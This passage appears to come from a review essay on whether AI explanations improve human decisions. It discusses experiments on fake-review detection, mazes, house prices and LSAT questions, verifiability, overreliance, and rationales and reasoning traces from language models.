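**Behavioural value** is how much the explanation actually improves people's decisions. The usual experiment measures it by comparing people who see the explanation with people who see everything except it.

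In an example with house prices, a home's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material would reduce an ideal estimator's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the estimator already had people's own guesses, the same facts would reduce the error by only 9 points, because the guesses reflect much of that information.

Researchers can calculate the theoretical and human-complementary values before they run a costly experiment with explanations. If either is small, the task is a poor test, because even a perfect explanation could hardly help. Hullman stresses in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability* that the task, not the explanation method, limits how much an explanation can help. Replacing LIME with SHAP may bring people closer to that limit but can't raise it.

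Hullman also criticises experiments that give participants one scoring rule and then judge them by another. The beer-review experiment did something similar, since it paid bonuses for high scores but compared average accuracy. A participant trying to earn a bonus might sensibly take risks that lower their average.

Unlike the other two, behavioural value can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretical value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who knows only how common fakes are.

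### Fake reviews and sentiment, measured again

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from Lai and Tan's fake-review experiment and from the beer and book reviews in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. The table shows their estimates of the behavioural value. The first and third rows are the gains from real and random highlights mentioned earlier.

| Task | What the explanation group also saw | What the comparison group saw | Change in accuracy |
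|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Highlighted words | The AI's answer | +10 points |
| Fake reviews | Two similar reviews | The AI's answer | +8 points |
| Fake reviews | Randomly highlighted words | The AI's answer | +7 points |
| Beer and book reviews | Various highlights | The AI's answer and its confidence | −2 to +1 points |

The estimates for fake reviews and sentiment use different baselines, as the third column shows, so they don't show that highlights help with fake reviews but not with sentiment. The fake-review estimates are relative to a group that saw only the AI's answer. Compared with Lai and Tan's group that was also told how accurate the AI was, people who saw highlights were 2.1 points less accurate, and those who saw similar reviews were 4.9 points less accurate. People in the sentiment experiments always saw the AI's confidence, so explanations there had to improve on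 a much stronger baseline.

The highlights also came from different methods. The main text describes the fake-review highlights as LIME, but according to the appendix they show the linear classifier's own word weights, as in the original experiment. Only the sentiment experiments used LIME, so these results provide no evidence that LIME helps people spot fake reviews.

The published fake-review data didn't include the highlights that participants saw, so Guo and colleagues recreated them from Lai and Tan's description. Using recreated highlights could affect the theoretical estimates, but not the behavioural ones, which depend only on people's answers.

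The ceiling in those theoretical estimates may also not be a true upper limit, as the appendix acknowledges. Participants read the full text of each review, but the ideal decision-maker sees only which cluster of similar reviews it belongs to. Guo and colleagues use clusters because every review is different, so an ideal decision-maker with access to the data could memorise which ones were fake. They accept a clustering only if its score on new reviews is less than one point below its score on the reviews used to build it.

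Random highlights helped only because they made people accept more answers from an accurate AI. This is a real benefit in Guo and colleagues' framework, because giving more weight to a good prediction is one way to use the available information better. But a positive behavioural value is not evidence that people understood or checked anything.

### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue, more narrowly, that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it matters little whether the explanation truly describes how the AI reached that answer.

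Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI says whether a route exists from the entrance to the exit. If it gives only its answer, a person has to trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check takes only as long as tracing the route, even if finding one would take a long search. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which nobody knows a fast general method of finding a solution, although any proposed solution is quick to check.

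If the drawn route runs through a wall, that route is wrong, but the recommended exit may still be correct because another route may lead to it. Small changes to the task can also remove the benefit of the drawing. Suppose the maze has three exits and the question is which one is closest to the entrance. Fok and Weld expect a drawing of the route to the recommended exit to be of little use, because the person still has to find routes to the other two. Drawing the shortest route to each exit should help, since the person can then compare them. Fok and Weld haven't tested this. They also think a drawing of 90% of a route would probably be good enough, because it saves most of the searching.

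Highlighted words usually don't allow this kind of check, but it depends on the question. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights those words in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that praises the special effects and the theme before concluding that the film was terrible. An AI wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. Every highlighted phrase is in the review and is positive, but the reader has to read to the end to discover the mistake.

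Highlights can still reveal an obvious error, such as an AI diagnosing lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely produces complementary performance. An AI is often wrong for a plausible reason, so nothing looks strange. It can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the explanation may lead people to reject a correct answer. Some answers also can't be checked at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend within two years.

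If people can check answers perfectly, even a very poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that names the object in a picture, chooses from 1,000 options and is right only 10% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time accepts its answer when it passes the check and otherwise decides alone. If their errors are independent, the expected accuracy is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

For a person who is right half the time, the same calculation gives 55%. An explanation that people can check can therefore help even if the AI is no more accurate than they are, whereas persuasion helps only if the AI is accurate enough.

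As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's recommendation in five of them, and all five teams achieved complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Explanations did not clearly produce this improvement in any of the other 24. Three of those teams also outperformed both the person and the AI, but so had teams without explanations.

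This clean split is weaker evidence than it looks. The results had already been published when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. The two groups also involved different tasks. The five successes came from mazes and questions with definite answers, while most of the failures came from predictions about things like crime, loans and prices. People may do better with AI on questions with definite answers for reasons other than verification. A fairer test would vary how easily people can check the explanation while keeping the task the same.

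### Do the two accounts conflict?

Guo and colleagues object that Fok and Weld's requirement is too strict. They read it as requiring an explanation to contain information about the right answer, which they argue only a completely uninformed person needs. Anyone with some knowledge of the subject can benefit from an explanation that merely points to parts of the input, if it helps them compare the AI's reasons with their own understanding. The hurried moderator in the invented example benefits in this way. The highlighted "Chicago" leads the moderator to notice the New York hotel, even though it doesn't prove anything.

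The objection is correct, but Fok and Weld's position already allows for most of it, because they describe verification as a matter of degree that depends on what the person knows. They could say that the moderator used a highlight to make a partial check. The photographs of similar meals in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment probably also allowed a partial check, since they helped people notice errors without proving anything.

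Proposition 1 doesn't separate the two sides either. The maze already contains the route, so an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from seeing it drawn, just as they gain nothing from a highlighted word. The drawing is valuable only because it saves a real person a great deal of effort.

They also define success differently. Guo and colleagues count any improvement over the same advice without an explanation, while Fok and Weld require the team to do better than both the person and the AI alone. Random highlights that raise accuracy by seven points but leave the team far below the AI succeed only by Guo and colleagues' standard. Fok and Weld accept that explanations often improve accuracy in this way when the AI is better than the person.

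Fok and Weld still disagree with Guo and colleagues about how often people can benefit from explanations they can't properly check. Theory can't settle this, but the small average effect in the pooled experiments, most of which used such explanations, fits Fok and Weld's pessimism better. Their account is also more useful for choosing an explanation, because a designer can ask in advance how someone would use the explanation to catch a mistake. Guo and colleagues' framework is more useful for finding out whether a task leaves any room for improvement.

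### Highlighting what the person is missing

If explanations help only by supplying information that people fail to use, a sensible design would identify and highlight that information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does this.

People can leave much of the information in an AI's predictions unused. In data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes, an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information available for the task, while people's own judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their final judgements contained only about 30%, less than half of what the predictions alone contained.

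The ILIV-SHAP method (ILIV stands for "instance-level information value") adds the features one at a time, as SHAP does. But it records how much each feature improves the score of an ideal decision-maker who already knows people's unaided judgements, rather than how far the feature moves the prediction. A feature that moves the prediction a long way gets a low value if those judgements already reflect it. The designer therefore has to collect the judgements first.

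Guo and colleagues tested the method with 421 people in the United States, who estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants first guessed from six facts about each house, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their guess. The researchers disguised two of the facts by labelling the year of remodelling "Feature X" and the quality of the materials "Feature Y", and by rescaling both so that the values meant nothing to participants.

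One AI used all six facts, including two that people couldn't understand, and the other used only the remaining four. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

Some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw SHAP values, and some saw SHAP values with highlights chosen by ILIV-SHAP. This last group read a note saying that the highlights marked where the model had information that people lacked. For one house, the missing fireplace lowered the prediction by $13,300 and Feature Y lowered it by only $6,200, but Feature Y came first in the list.

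The table shows how many percentage points people's error fell between their first and second guesses.

| AI | Prediction only | SHAP | SHAP and ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used all six facts | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Used the four readable facts | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the AI that used all six facts, the new highlights improved on both SHAP (p = 0.002) and the prediction alone (p = 0.010) by about one point. Ordinary SHAP values brought no gain with either AI, which fits the pooled evidence.

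With the other AI, the new highlights reduced the benefit of the advice by about one point. The confidence interval for the highlights lies entirely below the one for the prediction alone but slightly overlaps the one for SHAP values. Averaged over both AIs, people's error fell by 6.0 to 6.2 points whichever explanation they saw. The highlights may have led people to think the AI had extra information when it had only the same facts they did. Before adding the highlights, a designer would therefore need good evidence that the AI has information its users lack.

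The p-values also make these differences look more certain than they are, because the tests treat the 12 answers from each person as independent and each group had only 62 to 79 people. Guo and colleagues had also expected the AI with the extra information to help people more overall, but the difference was small and not significant (p = 0.555). Among people who saw no explanation, the AI without the extra information helped slightly more.

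The gain doesn't look like simple persuasion. People who saw the new highlights with the better-informed AI ended up further from its predictions, on average, than people who saw SHAP values or no explanation. Their final guesses differed from the predictions by an average of 30.3% of the sale price. If the AI's error on their houses was the usual 14.3%, their own average error must have been at least 16%, so they probably did worse than the AI alone. (A few extreme guesses may account for much of that average.)

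The result counts against a strict reading of the verifiability thesis, because nobody could check whether a Feature Y of 100 should lower a price by $6,200, yet highlighting it helped. It doesn't contradict Fok and Weld's own claim, though, since the human-AI team probably didn't beat the AI.

Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they built the gap in people's knowledge into the task. Real users may lack information that nobody has deliberately hidden, and in that case ILIV-SHAP could help to find it. A simpler remedy in this experiment would have been to tell people that Feature X was the year of remodelling and Feature Y the quality of the materials, but no group received this information.

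## Why do people accept wrong advice when it comes with an explanation?

In the beer-review experiment, explaining the AI's top answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. Researchers have suggested that people may take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, find the explanation too much work to check, lack a firm opinion of their own, or feel that the AI now shares responsibility for the decision. These reasons lead to different predictions about when an explanation will do harm.

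### Explanations as a sign of competence

A moderator who sees highlighted words may assume that the system is competent because it can point to evidence. If so, the presence of an explanation matters more than its content. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) mentions a classic finding that people more readily agree to let someone use a photocopier when the request includes an empty reason, such as "because I have to make copies". It also cites an experiment in which uninformative explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. That experiment measured trust, but in Lai and Tan's study, random highlights also made people accept the AI's answers more often.

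People can also be persuaded by explanations they have barely read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. Some also saw which facts about the student had most influenced the AI's advice, shown as colours in the data table, a bar chart or written text.

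In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those tested missed it. They weren't necessarily careless, since the AI had agreed with their first answer every time and they had little reason to read on. Across all cases, people spent about half as long on their second answer when the AI agreed with them.

The written text was the most persuasive format for people with no experience of AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. But the text and the bar chart were tested in a later round of the study with a different AI, so their effect may not be due to the format alone.

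Tone seems to matter less, at least for numerical judgements. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) reports three experiments. In one, 215 people rated ten defendants' risk of reoffending on a ten-point scale, first alone, then with an AI's score and a neutrally worded reason, and finally with the same score and the reason in an assigned tone. A humorous version described a 51-year-old as "more into knitting than committing crimes". Tone made no measurable difference to how much people changed their ratings (p = 0.95), although it affected their confidence (p = 0.042).

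In another experiment, 338 people gave their opinions on controversial questions such as whether zoos should exist, and tone did affect how far they agreed (p = 0.002). People may be easier to sway when they have no score to rely on. However, participants in the reoffending task had already rated the same defendants with the same AI score, so tone had little chance to change their ratings. Okoso and colleagues also kept the content constant and did not test wrong advice, so their results can't show whether tone matters more than content.

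### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is a choice, though not always a conscious one. A person given a recommendation can accept it with no effort, solve the problem alone, or check the recommendation. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem, and if getting the right answer is worth the effort. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the advice without checking.

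In five experiments, 731 people recruited online had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, while people working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The mazes were easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). Without an explanation, people accepted wrong advice more often on medium mazes than on easy ones. The table shows how the other changes affected overreliance.

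| Comparison | Mazes | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn route vs the AI's answer alone | Easy, medium | No measurable difference |
| Drawn route vs the AI's answer alone | Hard | Lower, in two experiments |
| Written directions vs the AI's answer alone | All sizes | No measurable difference |
| Drawn route vs written directions | Medium, hard | Lower |
| Route that turns blue after crossing a wall vs ordinary drawn route | Hard | Lower, with an average of 0% |
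| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze vs 1 cent | Hard | Lower |

The written directions described the same route as the drawing, but in the form "left, up, right", so people had to trace it themselves. Checking the route took far more work, and the benefit disappeared. At the other extreme, the 15 people who saw the route turn blue after it crossed a wall accepted none of the AI's wrong answers, so people can evidently reject bad advice when they can see at a glance that it is bad.

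In the last experiment, 76 people repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. On medium mazes, they were willing to give up about 19 more credits for a drawn route than for written directions. They were also willing to give up about 17 more credits for a drawn route on medium mazes than on easy ones. These preferences match the account, although the sums were tiny, since 100 credits on a medium maze were worth ten cents.

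These experiments are the clearest evidence that explanations don't always increase overreliance. They had a prediction-only baseline, the researchers registered most of their hypotheses in advance, and the result for hard mazes appeared again in a second group of people. In the first experiment, the drawn route also made people more accurate on hard mazes.

The evidence that the benefit depends on difficulty is weaker. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the drawn route reduced overreliance by 0.16 on easy mazes, 0.92 on medium ones and 1.74 on hard ones. The 95% intervals for easy mazes (−1.68 to 2.17) and hard mazes (0.89 to 2.76) overlap widely, so the route may have helped on easier mazes too.

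The explanations in the maze task were also unusually good. Every correct recommendation came with a valid route, and every wrong one came with a visible mistake, such as a route that crossed a wall. Highlighting "Chicago" in a hotel review gives readers no comparable way to spot an error. The maze results therefore support explanations that people can check easily, but offer little reassurance about LIME or SHAP.

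### What people already know about the task

When an explanation contains no visible mistake, people have to compare it with their own sense of the task. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud while they did this. Half predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

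Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with advice that was wrong in six. They saw a LIME explanation for eight cases and the two most similar past cases for the other eight, each with the AI's prediction and the right answer.

Participants overrode the AI because they had a strong feeling about the answer, disagreed with how the AI used a particular feature, or noticed a sign that the AI was unreliable. One participant, for example, knew that truck drivers can earn good money and ignored the AI. Another, who knew little about the occupation in question, found the explanation believable and felt more comfortable relying on the AI.

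Participants often did not override the AI's wrong advice when they saw a LIME explanation. In 18 cases, participants who had been right on their own switched to the AI's wrong answer after seeing the explanation. In eight of these, they said they had no strong view and deferred to the AI; in six, they agreed with the explanation; and in four, they disagreed with it but followed the advice anyway. One participant complained that the highlights in the biographies made them "think less".

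Similar cases worked better. With them, participants got 71% right in both tasks, compared with about 60% alone and 62.5% for the AI. With LIME, they got 61% of incomes and 64% of professions right. The researchers' detailed counts show where the difference came from:

| Advice | Correct answers with LIME | Correct answers with similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 114 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Wrong | 16 of 78 | 34 of 78 |

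The whole advantage came from cases where the advice was wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that similar cases interfere less with people's intuition, teach them about the task and reveal when the AI is unreliable. Their counts mainly support the last explanation. In 23 of the 78 cases with wrong advice, the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases. Participants got 15 of those 23 right alone and 20 right with the examples. In the other 55 cases, their correct answers fell from 23 to 14. With LIME, correct answers on wrong advice fell from 31 to 16.

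Similar cases therefore helped mostly by showing people the AI's past mistakes, which warned them much as a low confidence score would have. People can notice that the AI got both similar cases wrong without knowing much about incomes or professions. Wang and Yin may have found less benefit from examples because they showed only ones that the AI had classified correctly. The numbers are small, though, and no group saw the AI's answer without an explanation.

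### Who feels responsible?

People may take less care over a decision if they think of the AI as the one making it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* with 200 people, who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half saw SHAP explanations. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, each participant abandoned one correct answer because of wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong answers because of correct advice.

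Participants then rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. The explanations made its reasoning seem clearer. People who found it clearer also considered the AI more competent and more responsible, and each of these beliefs was associated with abandoning more correct answers. But among people with similar views on competence and responsibility, those who found the reasoning clearer abandoned fewer correct answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce overreliance through scrutiny but increase it through trust and responsibility.

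The experiment doesn't establish that explanations shift responsibility, because only the explanations were randomly assigned. Their correlation with responsibility was 0.10, and with the number of abandoned correct answers it was about the same. With 200 people, either correlation could easily be due to chance. The responsibility ratings also came after the decisions, so people who had followed the AI may have assigned it responsibility to justify what they had done.

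The protective effect of clarity is doubtful too. It appears only after adjusting for competence and responsibility, which were closely related to clarity. Without that adjustment, people who found the AI clearer abandoned slightly more correct answers (r = 0.139). The stronger finding is that people who held the AI more responsible gave up more correct answers (r = 0.316), whatever the cause.

### When a doubtful explanation undoes correct advice

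Scrutinizing an explanation can also lead people to reject correct advice when the AI is right for a bad reason, as Fok and Weld warned. For example, in Chen and colleagues' experiment, there were 95 cases with LIME explanations where both the participant's first answer and the AI's advice were correct. Participants switched to a wrong answer in six of them, mostly because they disagreed with some detail, such as how much weight the AI gave to a person's occupation. This never happened in the 88 comparable cases where the explanations were similar examples.

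When an AI is accurate, rejecting even a small share of its correct recommendations because of flawed explanations can outweigh the benefit of catching its errors. The maze experiments couldn't reveal this problem because correct recommendations always came with valid routes. If an explanation had sometimes drawn a line through a wall to the correct exit, it would have led people who checked the route to reject a correct answer.

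### Do some people resist wrong advice better?

The evidence so far weakly suggests that people who enjoy thinking benefit less from explanations than other people do. Psychologists call the enjoyment of thinking "need for cognition" and measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems".

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications. Some saw feature attributions for the application in front of them, and others saw a more general account of how the model worked. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, people with a low need for cognition copied its answer 11% of the time with feature attributions and 28% with the general account. Among people with a high need for cognition, the figures were 24% and 17%.

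Cau and Spano conclude that feature attributions help less analytical people resist uncertain advice but persuade more analytical people to follow it. The more analytical people might use the attributions to build a case for the AI's answer. But the result is based on 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041), and the study had no group without an explanation. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's statistical model, which implies copying rates of 62% to 81% for job applications, although the pattern is the same.

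In the maze experiments, need for cognition did not measurably change the effect of the drawn route on hard mazes, although the researchers had predicted it would. On medium mazes, the route seemed to help people more if they had a low need for cognition, but this result came from an exploratory analysis.

Experience with AI appears to make people more sceptical of both correct and wrong advice. In Spillner and colleagues' study, experienced people switched to wrong advice less often than inexperienced people (32.3% against 40.2%), but they also switched to correct advice slightly less often (47.1% against 51.0%).

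Knowledge of the task might matter as well. In Chen and colleagues' study, the five people who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% when shown similar cases. However, people selected for low scores tend to do better next time anyway, because their low scores were partly bad luck.

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) found that the explanations people value also depend on the person and the situation, but it measured ratings, not decisions. In Chen and colleagues' study, seven of the 11 people who preferred LIME did better when shown similar cases. Letting users choose their favourite explanation is therefore not a reliable way to give them the one that helps them most.

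### Where the accounts disagree

The written maze directions help test two of the accounts. If people treat any explanation as a sign of competence, the directions should have increased overreliance. Instead they made little difference, as expected if people weigh up effort, because the directions were tedious to check. Presenting an explanation is therefore not always enough to persuade people.

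Lack of engagement with the explanation also doesn't easily explain, on its own, why people accept wrong advice. If it did, people who spend longer on an explanation should be harder to mislead. But the written explanations in the dropout study took people about four times as long as advice without an explanation, and they misled inexperienced people the most. Chen and colleagues' participants still followed wrong advice after seeing LIME, even though they were thinking aloud, which should have made them more attentive.

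These results make sense if reading an explanation is different from checking an answer. A text about which grades and debts influenced a forecast gives the reader no way to see that the forecast is wrong. Someone who can't check the answer has to rely on a prior opinion or on how convincing the explanation seems. Signs of competence should then matter most when checking is impossible or takes too much effort, which would explain why random highlights persuaded people on hotel reviews and written directions did not persuade them on mazes.

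If this combined account is right, encouraging people to think harder should help only when the explanation or their own knowledge gives them a way to find the error. The bonus experiment doesn't test this, because a determined person can always solve a maze. A better test would offer the same bonus on a task like the dropout forecasts, where even a careful reader may have no way to tell that the AI is wrong. Under the responsibility account, the bonus should still make people less willing to defer, even if they can't find the error, because a larger stake should make them feel that the decision is theirs.

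## Do written rationales from language models work better than highlighted features?

A written rationale can explain why "Chicago" might be a sign of a fake review, which highlighting the word can't do. But language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, including a wrong one. People who can't check the answer may judge it by how convincing the reason seems, so a rationale could also make wrong advice harder to reject. Few experiments have compared rationales with feature attributions directly. Most experiments on rationales compare an answer that has one with the answer alone, and the results range from no benefit to a very large one.

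### Rationales, reasoning traces and summaries

When a language model labels a hotel review fake, three kinds of text could come with its answer:

- A post-hoc rationale justifies the answer after the model has given it. It might point out that the writer mentions no room, staff or price.
- A reasoning trace is the text that some models generate before they answer. It can run to several pages, with calculations, false starts and repeated checks.
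- A summary condenses the trace to a few paragraphs. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show their users summaries instead of full traces.

A written rationale doesn't have to describe how the model reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use "explanation" for any details that give reasons why an answer is correct, whether or not those reasons helped produce it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer, and plausible if it makes sense to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes both from utility, which is whether the explanation helps people do what they are trying to do.

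A rationale written after the answer can have no connection to how the model reached that answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek R1 solved exam problems, and the researchers told a different model, DeepSeek V3, to explain why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. A summary can leave out the step where the reasoning failed. A full trace at least comes before the answer, but Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached correct answers after traces that made no sense.

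Participants said the post-hoc rationale helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the actual traces.

For a single decision, this may not matter much. As Fok and Weld argued, an explanation can help people if it lets them check the answer, even if it doesn't describe how the AI works. A moderator can look for a room or a price in the review, whichever model wrote the explanation.

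### Rationales and heatmaps on visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of explanation on the same type of puzzle. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and participants chose the missing panel from eight options. The 100 participants were science and engineering students, 20 in each of five groups. Each student solved ten puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six.

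One group saw the AI's answer with a short rationale. Another saw it with a heatmap, a feature attribution somewhat like LIME. To make the heatmap, software blacks out one small square of the picture at a time and records how much the AI's score for its answer changes. The other groups saw the answer alone, the answer with a probability for every option, or no AI advice.

Students working alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right. The four groups with AI advice got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences between them. So nearly all the benefit came from the AI's answer, and the results show no sign that rationales worked better than heatmaps. Students who read rationales recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%, but the differences in recovery between the groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055).

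The groups differed in more than the type of explanation. The rationales came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, and the heatmaps from DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles. The researchers also had to choose a separate set of puzzles for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. With 20 people per group, they could easily have missed a difference of several points.

In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing a rationale or heatmap. The table shows averages over both kinds of explanation.

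| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate without making them more confident. The explanation didn't improve their accuracy, but it raised their confidence by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.010), though only a fifth of a point. On the puzzles where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.67% both before and after people saw the explanations.

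### A large gain on law school questions

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They divided 80 students into four groups of 20 and gave everyone the same kind of advice from GPT-5. The researchers again chose ten questions so that the AI got six right.

| What students saw | Followed correct advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Accuracy |
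|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and GPT-5's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read GPT-5's rationales did significantly better than every other group. Persuasion alone can't explain this, because a student who copied every AI answer would have got 60% right. Of the 24-point gain over students who saw only the AI's answer, 16 points came from accepting more correct advice and 8 from catching more errors.

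The difference in prompts may be one reason. Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-5 for one or two sentences about each of the four options, whereas for the visual puzzles they had asked Claude to explain only its chosen answer. Students saw GPT-5's text unedited. When GPT-5 picked the wrong option, its description of the right one may still have been accurate, so a careful reader could have noticed that it fitted the question best. Cohen and colleagues suggest a different reason, that words suit a verbal task better than a visual one. Their experiments can't separate these reasons, because the model and the prompt both changed along with the task.

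By contrast, explanations had no measurable benefit in the 2021 LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues. That comparison was tougher because even participants without explanations saw the AI's confidence and learned the right answer after each question. Cohen and colleagues mention no such feedback. But confidence scores would probably not have closed the gap in their experiment, because GPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, and students who saw the probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer.

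The quality of the rationales is a more likely reason. Bansal and colleagues wrote the expert rationales in the table, including persuasive arguments for wrong answers. Students who read them scored seven points higher than those who saw only the AI's answer, but Cohen and colleagues don't report that difference as significant. So only the new rationales produced a clear benefit, and the old ones again did not.

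The new result still needs to be repeated in a larger study. The recovery rates rest on the same four wrong recommendations, each judged by 20 people per group. People recovered in 38 of 80 cases with GPT-5's rationales and 22 of 80 without them. The paper also reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one of them is probably a mistake. The students with rationales did better than the AI, but no group worked without it, so we don't know whether they did better than they would have alone. The prediction-only group was also easy to improve on, since it would have scored 11.5 points higher by copying every AI answer.

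### More acceptance of right and wrong answers

Other experiments with language models fit the older pattern better. In a preregistered experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions and advice from a fictional AI called Theta. They prepared Theta's responses in advance with two commercial chatbots, and varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources.

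People relied more on Theta's answers when they came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They were also more confident in their own final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This is a concern because asking one is a way to discover that a chatbot is wrong.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), 240 people judged whether the price of a used car was reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. The model's rationales raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). They made no clear difference to how often people overrode wrong advice (a drop of 2.3 points). In the formula for team accuracy, accepting more correct advice adds about 3.5 points (0.75 × 4.7) and overriding fewer errors subtracts about 0.6 (0.25 × 2.3), for a gain of about 2.9 points.

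Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers, whereas the car experiment found no clear change. These results don't conflict, because only a quarter of the cases in the car experiment had wrong advice, and its margin of error doesn't rule out a moderate increase.

The same experiment tested another way to show what an answer was based on. Some participants saw two extra verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the car's photographs and one based only on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the advice more likely to be right, but people treated it as confirmation. Showing verdicts that agreed raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing verdicts that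 disagreed changed neither rate.

A rationale that lists several supporting points may mislead people in a similar way, because the points look like separate evidence but can all come from one mistaken assumption in the model.

### Do reasoning traces only persuade?

Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and post-hoc rationales "persuasive but not informative". They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them correct, and earned 25 cents for each answer they accurately judged as right or wrong.

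The study had five groups of 25 people. The paper's main results table doesn't list how often they accepted wrong answers, but that rate follows from the other figures. Because half the AI's answers were right, the share of wrong answers people accepted equals 100% plus the share of right answers they accepted, minus twice their accuracy.

| Text shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
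|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Post-hoc rationale | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Full traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by only about 2. If traces only made answers more persuasive, both figures should have risen by similar amounts. Another table in the paper gives slightly different rates, in which acceptance of wrong answers doesn't rise (54.2% without traces and 54.0% with them). In both sets of figures, people with traces were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people without them. Persuasion alone explains the results for post-hoc rationales a little better, since these raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points, but they also raised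 acceptance of right answers by 14.

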